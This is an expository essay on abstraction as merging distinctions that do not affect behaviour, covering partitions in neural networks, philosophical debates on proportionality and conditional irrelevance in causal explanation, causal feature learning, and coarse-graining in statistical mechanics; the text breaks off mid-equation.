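# Abstraction in neural networks as discarding distinctions that do not affect behaviour

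## Abstraction as grouping cases that produce the same behaviour

Abstraction, in one widely used sense, means treating different cases as the same whenever the difference between them does not change what a system does. A shop scale that prices apples by weight shows the same price for a red bag and a green bag of equal weight, so the two bags count as one case for pricing. Philosophers use the idea to say which details an explanation can leave out, and physicists use it when they describe an enormous number of molecules by a temperature and a pressure. Machine learning researchers have tried to measure which differences between inputs remain inside a trained neural network and which disappear.

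Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018), in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, describe abstraction as clustering followed by forgetting. For example, sorting vertebrates into fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals discards the difference between a penguin and an eagle. The names of the groups don't matter. A classifier that labels every man a woman and every woman a man is always wrong, but it is the same abstraction as a perfect classifier because it divides people into the same two groups.

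### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small numerical steps, in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and puts the total through a fixed non-linear function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and the next layer does the same thing to them. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write this as

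h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k)

where h_k is the list of activations at layer k, W_k is the table of weights, b_k holds the constants and σ is the non-linear function. The last layer's activations are the output, for example a probability for each kind of object that the photograph might show.

The weights usually start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The people who train a network choose the examples and the measure of error. They do not normally choose what the middle layers compute, so they have to find out after training which distinctions those layers preserve.

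The weights are fixed once training ends, so in an ordinary network the activations at a given layer depend only on the input x. These activations are the layer's representation of the input, which can be written as a function h(x).

### Partitions and sufficiency

An equivalence relation is a rule for treating things as the same that meets three conditions. Everything is the same as itself (reflexivity). If *a* is the same as *b*, then *b* is the same as *a* (symmetry). If *a* is the same as *b* and *b* is the same as *c*, then *a* is the same as *c* (transitivity). The relation divides a set into non-overlapping classes that together contain every element. This collection of classes is called a partition. The quotient of the set by the relation is the set in which each class is a single element.

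One partition is coarser than another if it merges some of the other's classes and splits none, and the other is then finer. In many pairs, neither partition is coarser. Yu and colleagues give the example of bats, dogs and eagles. "Mammal" groups bats with dogs, "flying animal" groups bats with eagles, and merging classes cannot turn one grouping into the other. The number of possible partitions also grows very fast, from 5 for three things to 15 for four and more than ten billion for sixteen. Some criterion is therefore needed to select the partition that matters, and on this account the criterion is behaviour.

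For any function f, two inputs x and x′ can be counted as equivalent when f(x) = f(x′). This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality is, so it partitions the inputs into classes. A partition is sufficient for f if an input's class is enough to work out f's value. The partition that f induces is sufficient, and it is the coarsest such partition, meaning that every other sufficient partition is finer. This is because if x and x′ share a class in any sufficient partition, that class fixes the value of f, so f(x) = f(x′), and x and x′ also share a class in f's partition.

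When outcomes are uncertain, the statistical version of this grouping is a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the simplest summary of an input that retains all its information about the outcome. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a good network should learn an approximation to one. Experiments are needed to test whether training achieves this.

A network's design can fix part of the partition before any training. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), normally with a signal that marks each token's position. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) considers a transformer without this signal. Its input reduces to a count of each token, and two inputs are equivalent when one list of counts is a multiple of the other. The sequences "a b", "b a" and "a a b b" are in the same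 class because only the proportions of the tokens matter. The space of inputs is the quotient under this relation, which has one element for each class.

When inputs are continuous, each class of inputs that produce the same output forms a surface. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) measures a small step in the input by how much it changes the output, so inputs in the same class are at distance zero from each other. Treating each class as a single point gives a quotient space that, under a technical condition on the network, has the same number of dimensions as the output. A network that turns 784 pixel values into one number therefore has classes of 783 dimensions, so its input can vary in many ways without changing the output. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*,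 trace such classes in trained networks. Roughly, the method computes how the output responds to small changes in the input, takes a short step in a direction where the response is zero, and repeats. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, extend the method to transformers for images and text.

### What a layer can merge

A network split at one of its layers can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is everything up to that layer and g is everything after it. If h merges two inputs x and x′, so that h(x) = h(x′), then g receives the same values for both and produces the same output. So no layer can merge two inputs that lead to different outputs.

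A merger is also permanent. Later layers have only the activations h(x) to work from, and if those are identical for two inputs then so is everything downstream. From input to output, the partition either stays as it is or gets coarser. Tishby and Zaslavsky put the same point in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the correct answer, Ŷ the network's output, and layer i comes after layer j, then

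I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h_j) ≥ I(Y; h_i) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ)

and information about the answer that one layer loses never comes back.

This argument assumes that all information about the input passes through the layer. Many networks, including transformers, have residual connections that carry activations around a block of layers and add them back in afterwards. A block may then produce the same activations for two inputs that the network's output distinguishes, because the residual connection carries the difference. For such networks, the argument applies to the complete state at a given depth, including the activations that bypass the block.

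### A four-bit example

A small circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes these definitions concrete. It takes four bits, grouped into two pairs, and outputs yes if the bits within each pair are equal in both pairs or in neither. It outputs yes for 0011, where both pairs have equal bits, and for 0110, where neither does. It outputs no for 0001, where only the first pair has equal bits.

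The circuit works in two steps. One intermediate variable, B₁, is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not; a second, B₂, does the same for the second pair. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. There are 16 possible inputs, and the intermediate variables sort them into four classes of four:

| First pair | Second pair | Inputs in the class | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 1 |
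| equal | unequal | 0001, 0010, 1101, 1110 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 0100, 0111, 1000, 1011 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 1 |

The output then merges the first class with the last and the two middle classes with each other, giving two classes of eight. The intermediate partition is finer than the output's and therefore sufficient, but it is not the coarsest sufficient partition. If all inputs are equally likely, identifying the input takes 4 bits, identifying its intermediate class takes 2, and identifying the answer takes 1. Each step therefore keeps less information about the input but the full 1 bit about the answer. Neither intermediate variable alone gives any information about the answer. For example, exactly half of the eight inputs with B₁ = 1 get a yes.

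Neural networks can compute this kind of function too, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contains a handmade one for pairs of objects.

Circuits that produce the same output can group inputs differently at intermediate steps. The answer is yes exactly when the number of ones is even, so a circuit could also compare the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the two comparisons agree. This circuit would be right on all 16 inputs, but its intermediate classes would be different, with 0000 sharing a class with 0101, 1010 and 1111. Neither set of four classes is coarser than the other.

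### Why a lookup table passes the test

Every function partitions its inputs by output, so any system can be said to treat inputs as the same when it gives them the same output. This includes a sixteen-row table that lists the answer for each four-bit input. The table sorts the inputs into the right two classes of eight, but nothing in it corresponds to a pair of bits being equal.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, makes a related argument about intelligence. It defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, so that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour and still differ in whether that behaviour is intelligent. Block's example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. It is usually described as looking up its replies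 in a huge table of sensible conversations. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the conclusion and locates the machine's deficiency in its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. Whichever view of intelligence is right, the table is a counterexample to any test for an abstraction inside a network that checks only outputs on a fixed list of inputs.

The difference matters in practice when the list changes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces and then meets a version with arrows that point up or down. If the child works by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, they only need to apply the same comparison to the arrows. A child who relies on a table cannot do this, because the table has no row for arrows.

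A claim about abstraction has to specify the inputs it covers. Suppose someone tests a network only on the eight inputs whose second pair is equal. The right answer is then whether the first pair is equal, so a network that discards the second pair gets a perfect score, but it gets the other eight inputs wrong. Whether the second pair is an irrelevant detail therefore depends on which inputs the claim covers. For a system that keeps running, the claim also has to specify a period of time, because two states can produce the same output now and different outputs later. A useful partition of the states may have to hold from one moment to the next.

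Anyone making this claim also has to specify where the merging happens and whether anything downstream uses the result. Geiger and colleagues show why use matters with a second circuit for the four-bit task. One of its intermediate variables records whether the first pair is equal. The other computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies it. Whether the first pair is equal and the final answer together determine whether the second pair is equal, so the two variables sort the sixteen inputs into exactly the four classes in the table above. A researcher who grouped the inputs by each circuit's intermediate states would therefore get the same groups for both circuits. Yet in the second circuit, changing the variable for the first pair has no effect on the output. For reasons like this, Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents a property only if it carries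 information about that property and the system uses the information to perform the task.

Grouping inputs by what they predict can likewise give different groups from grouping them by what they cause. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define two partitions of a set of images relative to some behaviour. The observational partition groups images after which the behaviour is equally probable. The causal partition groups images that would make the behaviour equally probable if an experimenter set the image and changed nothing else. In their example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but a hidden factor produces the vertical bar and also makes the behaviour more likely, so the two are correlated. The observational partition therefore distinguishes images by whether they have a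 vertical bar, and the causal partition does not. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in a vanishingly small set of cases, the causal partition is the same as the observational one or coarser. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the same construction for effects as well as causes, with each equivalence class being one value of the high-level variable.

Researchers can avoid this problem for a network's inputs by choosing them freely. The problem remains for intermediate activations, because the input influences both an activation and the output, so the two can be correlated even when the activation does not affect the output.

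### Nearly the same is not an equivalence relation

So far "the same" has meant exactly equal, which is a very demanding standard for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that under common conditions a transformer language model never gives two different prompts the same final representation at the last token, which it uses to predict the next token. Because the network's components are smooth, for any two prompts the weight settings that make their representations coincide form a set of measure zero. A random starting point misses this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions, defined as distances below 0.000001. In the small version of GPT-2, the distances between the closest prompts grew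 with depth. Representations can still coincide exactly if the numbers are rounded, the units use a non-smooth function, or two tokens have identical embeddings.

This result depends on defining behaviour as the full list of real numbers the model outputs. Under that definition, this kind of language model abstracts from nothing, because every prompt is in a class of its own. If behaviour is instead defined as the single most probable next token, the same model can have no more classes than there are tokens in its vocabulary. There are vastly more possible prompts than tokens, so an enormous number of prompts must share a class.

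Counting outputs as the same when they are close does not give an equivalence relation, because closeness is not transitive. Suppose a network answers the four-bit question with a number between 0 and 1, and two outputs match if they are within 0.05 of each other. If three inputs produce 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the second output matches both of the others, but the first and third differ by 0.08 and do not match. No partition of these inputs puts together exactly the pairs that match.

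Chaining restores transitivity by putting any outputs connected by a series of short steps into one class. But 26 outputs spaced 0.04 apart run all the way from 0 to 1, so chaining would merge a firm no with a firm yes. Cutting the scale into fixed bins also gives a true partition, but an edge at 0.55 would separate 0.549 from 0.551 while 0.501 and 0.549 stay together. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups units rather than inputs. It merges units in the same layer whose values lie within a tolerance ε of each other on a chosen set of inputs, so that a smaller network can stand in for the original when someone wants to verify its behaviour. Closeness alone does not determine which units go together, so the method uses a heuristic to group them. Even the partitions of Chalupka and colleagues face this difficulty in practice, because they require equal probabilities and an experimenter has only estimates.

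*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) measures how much an abstraction loses, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. It defines an abstraction as a short summary of a system together with a set of queries about that system. To score an abstraction, one answers the queries from the real system and then from the summary alone, spreading probability as evenly as possible over whatever the summary leaves open. The difference between the two sets of answers is the "leak". A leak of zero means that the summary is sufficient for those queries, but small leaks are normal. The leak depends heavily on the choice of queries. If every query has the same answer whatever the state of the system, every summary has a leak of zero.

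Millidge also points out that not every abstraction is a grouping. A physicist's frictionless plane is a false description that leaves out friction, not a group of real planes treated as one. It works when friction hardly affects the answer. Partitions cover abstraction by merging, which is the kind researchers have mostly tried to measure in networks, but not idealisations like this one.

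## The pigeon that pecks at red and the details an explanation can omit

Philosophers have long argued about how finely an explanation should describe a cause. The standard example, which Stephen Yablo gave in 1992, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being red seems to explain the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

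The pigeon example illustrates a larger dispute about sciences such as psychology and economics, which explain events without mentioning atoms. Leaving atoms out is convenient, since nobody could keep track of them all. Philosophers dispute whether, even for someone who could calculate anything, such an explanation could be better than one from fundamental physics.

### Proportionality

Yablo's answer is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than that. His condition compares a property with more general and more specific versions of itself. Red is a more general version of scarlet. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, pictures this as a small region inside a larger one, in a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. A property C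 is proportional to an effect E when:

1. for every more general version of C, if it had been present without C, E would not have occurred; and
2. for every more specific version of C, if C had been present without it, E would still have occurred.

"Red" meets both conditions. "Scarlet" fails condition 1, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a red target of another shade, and "coloured" fails condition 2, because the pigeon would have ignored a target of another colour.

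James Woodward restated the idea in terms of variables, which can take two or more values. On his account, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by any other route. By this standard the scarlet colour is a cause, since swapping the scarlet target for a blue one stops the pecking. But citing scarlet leaves out the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

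Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality required a cause variable to give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and to have no extra values that make no difference to the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, reads this as a demand that the values of cause and effect match one to one, and shows that it does not favour red. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, matches the effect as perfectly as red and not-red does, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The same problem arises for causes other than colour. If a pigeon pecks whenever a weight of at least 20 grams sits on its back, "30 grams or 10 grams" passes the test as well as "at least 20 grams or less". For any event, one can construct a variable that passes by pairing the exact circumstances before it with some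 other exact circumstances in which it would not have happened.

The one-to-one requirement also excludes legitimate causes. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober pointed out that two different values of a cause can have the same effect. If Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6.

Woodward accepted both points and replaced the condition with a comparison. Other things being equal, the better of two true causal claims about the same effect is the one that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes. His reply to Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* similarly describes proportionality as the extent to which a causal claim represents the full range of dependency relations. By this standard, the function with two routes to 6 does well, while the scarlet-cyan variable does badly because it gives no information about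 crimson or green.

However, a very detailed description can also satisfy Woodward's revised condition. A list of every shade in the spectrum that marks the ones that make the pigeon peck captures the whole pattern of dependence, though it is longer than "red". The condition therefore permits the coarse description but doesn't require it.

### Conditional irrelevance

Permission to use the coarse description depends on a fact about the pigeon: once the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Let L be a detailed variable, U a coarser one and E the outcome. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U when:

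- some intervention on U would change E;
- some intervention on L would change E; and
- while U keeps the same value, no intervention on L would change E.

If U is computed from L by a function q, the last requirement is that for any two detailed states l and l′,

q(l) = q(l′) implies E(l) = E(l′)

where E(l) is the outcome that follows from setting L to l, or the probability of the outcome if chance is involved. This is the definition of a sufficient partition. Conditional irrelevance adds that the outcome must depend on both variables in the first place, and that the dependence must be causal rather than a matter of correlation.

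Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, notes that chemists can ignore most of what happens inside an atomic nucleus. The nuclear forces do matter to chemistry, because atoms could not exist if those forces were very different. But they affect chemical behaviour only through a few quantities, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, and given those, further detail about the interior is irrelevant.

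A detail is irrelevant only relative to an outcome. Someone explaining radioactive decay needs the nuclear forces that a chemist explaining bonding can leave out. If the pigeon pecked faster at brighter reds, the shade of red would affect how fast it pecks but not whether it pecks. The outcome can also be the future coarse state, and it is a separate question whether the current coarse description is enough to predict that.

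Philosophers have often defended higher-level explanations by pointing to multiple realisability, meaning that different lower-level states can amount to the same higher-level state. Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition, because it also requires that the differences between those lower-level states never change the outcome. The property of not being scarlet is multiply realisable, since blue and crimson targets both have it, but it fails conditional irrelevance because the pigeon pecks at the crimson target and ignores the blue one. Woodward does not count a higher-level variable as a cause if its effect varies in this way with how someone sets it.

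Few real cases meet the strict condition, and Woodward allows for weaker ones. The detail may be irrelevant except in very rare states, or irrelevant only within the normal range of values. He doesn't expect the detail to be irrelevant in every case. Facts about neurons probably still matter to many psychological outcomes when all the psychological variables are fixed, and an explanation that combines neural and psychological variables will then be better than a purely psychological one.

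Haug argues that a detail can be irrelevant even when the higher-level state has only one possible realisation. His main example is Hilary Putnam's square peg, which is 15/16 of an inch across and fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a one-inch round one. Putnam explained this by the objects' shapes, sizes and rigidity, and supported his choice by saying that the peg could be made of anything rigid. Haug replies that the peg's chemical bonds would be irrelevant even if only one material were possible. He also considers a sphere that moves in a straight line without rotating. One set of equations describes its linear motion, and a second set adds an equation for its rotation, which is zero. The first set omits an irrelevant detail, but a partition of the spheres cannot capture this difference because both sets pick out the same spheres.

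### Two related accounts

Christian List and Peter Menzies use a notion very close to conditional irrelevance. They call a higher-level causal relation realisation-insensitive if it would still hold when the higher-level cause was realised differently. The relation between red and pecking is realisation-insensitive because it holds for every shade of red. Unlike Woodward, List and Menzies treat proportionality as part of what makes a causal claim true, so if the relation is realisation-insensitive, red is the cause and scarlet is not. Woodward accepts both as causes but considers the claim about scarlet less informative. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, List and Menzies would say that scarlet, rather than red, was the cause.

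In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens starts with a detailed causal model of an event, which is a set of true statements that together entail the event in a way that follows the causal process. He then deletes statements or makes them less precise for as long as the model still entails the event. In the pigeon's case, "the target was scarlet" can become "the target was red", because the pecking still follows, but it cannot become "the target was coloured". On his account, the statements that remain describe the factors that made a difference to the event.

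This procedure needs a limit, because otherwise "the target was red" could be weakened to "the target was red or someone tickled the pigeon", provided tickling also makes it peck. Strevens therefore requires the model to be cohesive, which roughly means that all the ways of satisfying it must be causally alike.

### Whether the choice of variables does the work

Franklin-Hall raises this difficulty against Woodward. One way to rule out the scarlet-cyan variable is to require that a cause variable cover every way in which the effect might come about. But suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then a variable with one value for red targets and all these other causes, and a second value for "none of the above", covers more possibilities than red does. If we reward coverage, we will have to prefer this variable,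 even though it gives almost no information about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. The same problem arises for most events, since most could have happened in several ways. Franklin-Hall also considers trading coverage off against stability, which is how well a causal relation holds up when background conditions change, and argues that this fails too. She traces the problem to Woodward's letting almost anything count as a variable, so that the choice of variables determines which explanation comes out best.

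Woodward replies that the lumped variable combines several distinct variables. An experimenter can change the target's colour and tickle the pigeon independently. A blindfold would stop the colour from causing pecking, but tickling would still cause it. A model with only the lumped variable cannot represent these facts, so by Woodward's own standard it represents less of the pattern of dependence than a model with separate variables.

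Grouping by outcome naturally produces the lump. For any fixed list of circumstances, the coarsest sufficient partition puts everything that makes the pigeon peck into one class. That class is red if the circumstances are just target colours, but it is Franklin-Hall's lump if they include food and tickles. Sufficiency alone cannot rule this out, just as it could not rule out the lookup table for the four-bit task. Woodward's blindfold changes the list. A blindfolded pigeon responds differently to a red target and a tickle, so a grouping that treats them as the same is no longer sufficient.

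Franklin-Hall is therefore right that we must choose something besides the pattern of dependence. On this analysis, we must choose the range of circumstances and interventions that the explanation has to cover. Woodward gives no general rule for when merging variables is legitimate. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to a volume on levels of explanation, similarly point out that we can always get a coarser description by dropping decimal places or other arbitrary details, but that this need not teach us anything about the system.

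Brad Weslake objects to Woodward's view that an explanation is better when it answers more questions about how things would have gone under different conditions. An explanation in terms of fundamental physics could in principle answer every such question, so Woodward's view implies that physics always gives the best explanation. Weslake thinks this is false. Franklin-Hall makes a similar objection.

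Woodward replies first that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and that being able to derive the answer in principle is not enough. In the 1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing how superconductivity depends on particular factors. Woodward also replies that a higher-level explanation does not need to be better than the physical one. If the omitted detail is conditionally irrelevant, the higher-level explanation is no worse, and that is a fact about the world as well as a convenience.

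Weslake proposes that higher-level explanations can be better because they apply to more possible systems, including physically impossible ones. The ideal gas law would hold in a world that obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward answers that it would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that its holding there adds nothing to an explanation of real gases. For him, the relevant fact is that the gas law follows from certain general features of real quantum mechanics.

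Anyone who accepts these replies gives up the claim that a higher-level explanation would still be better for someone with unlimited powers of calculation. But to decide which distinctions can be dropped, we only need the higher-level explanation to be no worse than the more detailed one.

### Proportionality and specificity as measurements

In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) show how to calculate proportionality. They distinguish it from specificity, which concerns how precisely one can control the effect through the cause. DNA is a more specific cause of an organism's development than the surrounding cellular machinery, because different changes to the DNA lead to different outcomes, whereas interfering with the machinery tends to cause broad disruption.

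Their measures use mutual information, calculated for interventions on the cause C so that hidden common causes cannot inflate it. Write I for this information, H(E) for the uncertainty about the effect in bits, and H(E, C) for the uncertainty about effect and cause together. Then

proportionality = I / H(E, C)

specificity of the cause for the effect = I / H(E)

and both run from 0 to 1. Proportionality reaches 1 only if cause and effect match one to one. Specificity reaches 1 if the value of the cause always settles the effect, however many values the cause has.

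Suppose that an experimenter shows a pigeon eight colours equally often, and four of them are shades of red. The formulas give the following values for the original pigeon and for a second one that also pecks at orange, one of the other four colours:

| Pigeon pecks at | Cause variable | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four reds | red or not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the four reds | exact colour | 0.33 | 1.00 |
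| the four reds | scarlet or not | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| the four reds and orange | red or not | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| the four reds and orange | exact colour | 0.32 | 1.00 |

For the first pigeon, red is more proportional than the exact colour, as Yablo's intuition suggests. But red is also more proportional for the second pigeon, even though "red or not" leaves out the fact that this pigeon also pecks at orange. The exact colour scores lower only because it has eight values and the effect has two. The missing distinction does show up in specificity, which drops from 1.00 to 0.57.

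A coarse variable computed from a finer one cannot have higher specificity than the finer one. If every detailed state sometimes occurs, the two have equal specificity exactly when the discarded detail is conditionally irrelevant. This fits Gebharter and Eronen's conclusion that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes have an independent standing, and that specificity is much more informative. It also fits Woodward's claim that a higher-level explanation can be no worse than a detailed one.

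### Constructing the cause from pixels

In all of these examples, somebody has already thought of "red" as a possible cause. A digital image is a long list of pixel values with no candidate causes identified. Chalupka and colleagues construct the cause variable from the pixels using a causal partition, which groups images by the effect of showing them. Once an image's class is fixed, the remaining detail in its pixels is conditionally irrelevant to the behaviour. Woodward cites this line of work as a more formal development of ideas similar to his own.

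In their example, an image contains a horizontal bar if one hidden coin lands heads, and a vertical bar if a second one does. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the behaviour has a base probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.5, and heads on the second coin directly adds 0.3. The middle column shows the probabilities for an observer who only watches images arrive. The last column shows them for an experimenter who draws the image. Drawing the image doesn't affect the second coin, so the coin adds 0.3 half of the time, whatever the image contains.

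| Bars in the image | Probability when observed | Probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The behaviour follows 65% of images with a vertical bar and 35% of those without one. Within each causal class, the observational classes differ in a variable that Chalupka and colleagues call the spurious correlate. Together with the cause, it holds all the information in the image about the behaviour.

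In this example the causal partition is coarser than the observational one, as the Causal Coarsening Theorem leads one to expect. But this can fail with different numbers. If the horizontal bar and the hidden factor each add 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar both have an observed probability of 0.5, so the observational partition merges them. The causal partition separates them, because their causal probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. Neither partition is then coarser than the other.

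Under the theorem's assumptions, such cases are rare coincidences. The set of possible images is finite, the behaviour has discrete values and occurs after the image, and a finite number of discrete hidden factors may influence both. The basic proof fixes how the behaviour depends on the image and the hidden factors, and how common each hidden state is, then lets the chance of each image vary. Two images with different effects on the behaviour can give it the same observed probability only if those chances satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions have zero volume in the space of possible chances, and there are only finitely many pairs of images, so almost every choice of chances avoids all the coincidences.

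Chalupka and colleagues also state the theorem for distributions that already share a given observational partition. They use this version to run fewer experiments, testing one image from each observational class and assuming that the others in the class have the same effect. This assumption is much less secure than the basic theorem, because the basic proof can set equal probabilities aside as coincidences, while here the equalities are given. Suppose an observer finds that vertical-only and horizontal-only images both have a probability of 0.5. The two kinds of image have the same effect only if images with no bars and images with both bars also have equal probabilities, and almost no choice of those two numbers makes them equal. Testing several images from each class is therefore safer. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* summarises the theorem as showing that the groupings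 can be learned from observation rather than experiment, but even the original procedure needs one experiment per class.

Even when the observational and causal partitions match, their probabilities can differ. Chalupka and colleagues consider images that are either all black or all white, with a hidden factor that influences both the image and the behaviour. If black and white images differ in both the behaviour they predict and the behaviour they cause, the two partitions have the same two classes. The observed difference in behaviour can still be larger or smaller than the effect of changing the image.

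They tested the method on a version of the bars example. A small neural network learned to predict the causal class, and a second procedure used it to alter images as little as possible while switching the class. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed to change the true cause. After twenty rounds of checking altered images and retraining, about 6% failed, and the procedure had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one. In another experiment, the behaviour was people's judgement of whether an image showed a particular handwritten digit, and errors again fell over successive rounds. But only the bars experiment tested whether the method could distinguish a cause from a correlate, because the digit labels came from people looking at images that the researchers had chosen, which left no hidden common cause to produce a misleading correlation.

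## Ink spreading in water and coarse-graining in statistical mechanics

The category "red" only has to predict whether the pigeon pecks. Physicists often need a coarse description that is also sufficient to predict its own future values. If they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, they want to work out its later temperature and pressure from the present ones, without going back to the molecules.

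Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles, contains many descriptions of this kind. The basic laws for particles work equally well in both directions of time, so a film of colliding molecules played backwards still shows a possible sequence of events. Yet ink spreads through water and does not gather into a drop again. Physicists derive equations for this spreading from the reversible laws by discarding detail, a procedure called coarse-graining. Critics suspect that the irreversibility comes from discarding detail and not from the ink. The philosopher Katie Robertson (2018) defends coarse-graining against these critics in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*.

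### Averaging over cells

The exact state of N simple particles consists of 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Physicists represent this state as a point in a 6N-dimensional space called phase space. They rarely know the exact point, so they work with a probability density ρ over the space. As the particles move, the density flows through phase space like an incompressible fluid, which can change shape but not volume.

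The physicist J. Willard Gibbs compared this flow to a drop of blue ink in a glass of water. The drop stretches into finer and finer threads until they run through the whole glass. A microscope would still show ink in the threads and clear water between them, and the volume of ink has not changed. From a distance, the water looks pale blue throughout. To describe the equivalent of this distant view, Gibbs divided phase space into small cells and replaced the density in each cell with its average. This keeps the probability of each cell but not how that probability is distributed inside it. Two densities therefore count as the same if they give every cell the same probability.

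Gibbs measured how spread out a density is by its entropy,

S = −k ∫ ρ ln ρ

where k is a constant and the integral runs over phase space. The entropy of the exact density never changes, because the flow preserves volume. The entropy of the averaged density can rise. For example, suppose that phase space has only 16 spots, in four cells of four, and that the density covers the four spots of one cell with probability 1/4 each. Measured in bits, its entropy is 2, with or without averaging. The particles' motion then shuffles the spots so that one of the four occupied spots ends up in each cell. Four spots are still equally likely, so the exact entropy is still 2 bits. But averaging now gives all 16 spots a probability of 1/16, and the coarse-grained entropy is 4 bits.

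Te Vrugt (2021) points out in *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* that averaging allows the entropy to rise but does not make it rise. Logically, the ink could stay where it is, or alternately spread and contract. In the 16-spot example, a shuffle that moved all four occupied spots together into another cell would leave the coarse-grained entropy at 2 bits.

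### Relevant and irrelevant parts

Gibbs's cells are one case of a more general method, which Robert Zwanzig published in 1960. It uses a projection P̂, an operation that discards some of the information in a density and has no further effect if one applies it again. The projection splits the density into two parts:

ρ_r = P̂ρ (the relevant part)

ρ_ir = ρ − P̂ρ (the irrelevant part)

Averaging over cells is one such projection. To derive Boltzmann's equation for dilute gases, physicists use a projection that keeps the probability that a single particle has a given position and momentum but discards the correlations between particles. In quantum mechanics, they can discard the terms that describe interference.

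For any of these projections, one can rewrite the exact law of motion as an equation for the relevant part:

∂ρ_r(t)/∂t = F̂ρ_ir(t₀) + ∫ Ĝ(t′) ρ_r(t − t′) dt′

where t₀ is the starting time, the integral covers the time since then, and F̂ and Ĝ are operators that depend on the exact law and the projection. The first term is the effect of irrelevant detail that was present at the start. The second is the effect of the relevant part's own history. History matters because the relevant part keeps leaving traces in the irrelevant detail, and these can influence it later. So far nothing is lost, and the equation is as reversible as the original law.

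Two assumptions simplify it. The first is that there is no irrelevant detail at the start, which removes the first term. The second is that Ĝ dies away within a short relaxation time, during which ρ_r hardly changes. The past values of ρ_r that still matter are then almost equal to the present one, and the equation becomes

∂ρ_r(t)/∂t ≈ D̂ρ_r(t)

where D̂ is the integral of Ĝ over time. An equation like this is autonomous, because it contains neither the irrelevant part nor an explicit dependence on the time. It is also irreversible. Physicists have confirmed particular versions of it for diffusion, for radioactive decay and for dilute gases settling into equilibrium.

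### Discarding detail at every step or once at the end

There are two ways to calculate the coarse density at a later time. One can follow the exact density all the way and discard the detail once, at the end. Or one can follow it for a short interval, discard the detail, follow what remains for another interval, and so on. If U is the exact law's effect over one interval, the two methods agree after n intervals when

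P̂Uⁿρ = (P̂U)ⁿP̂ρ

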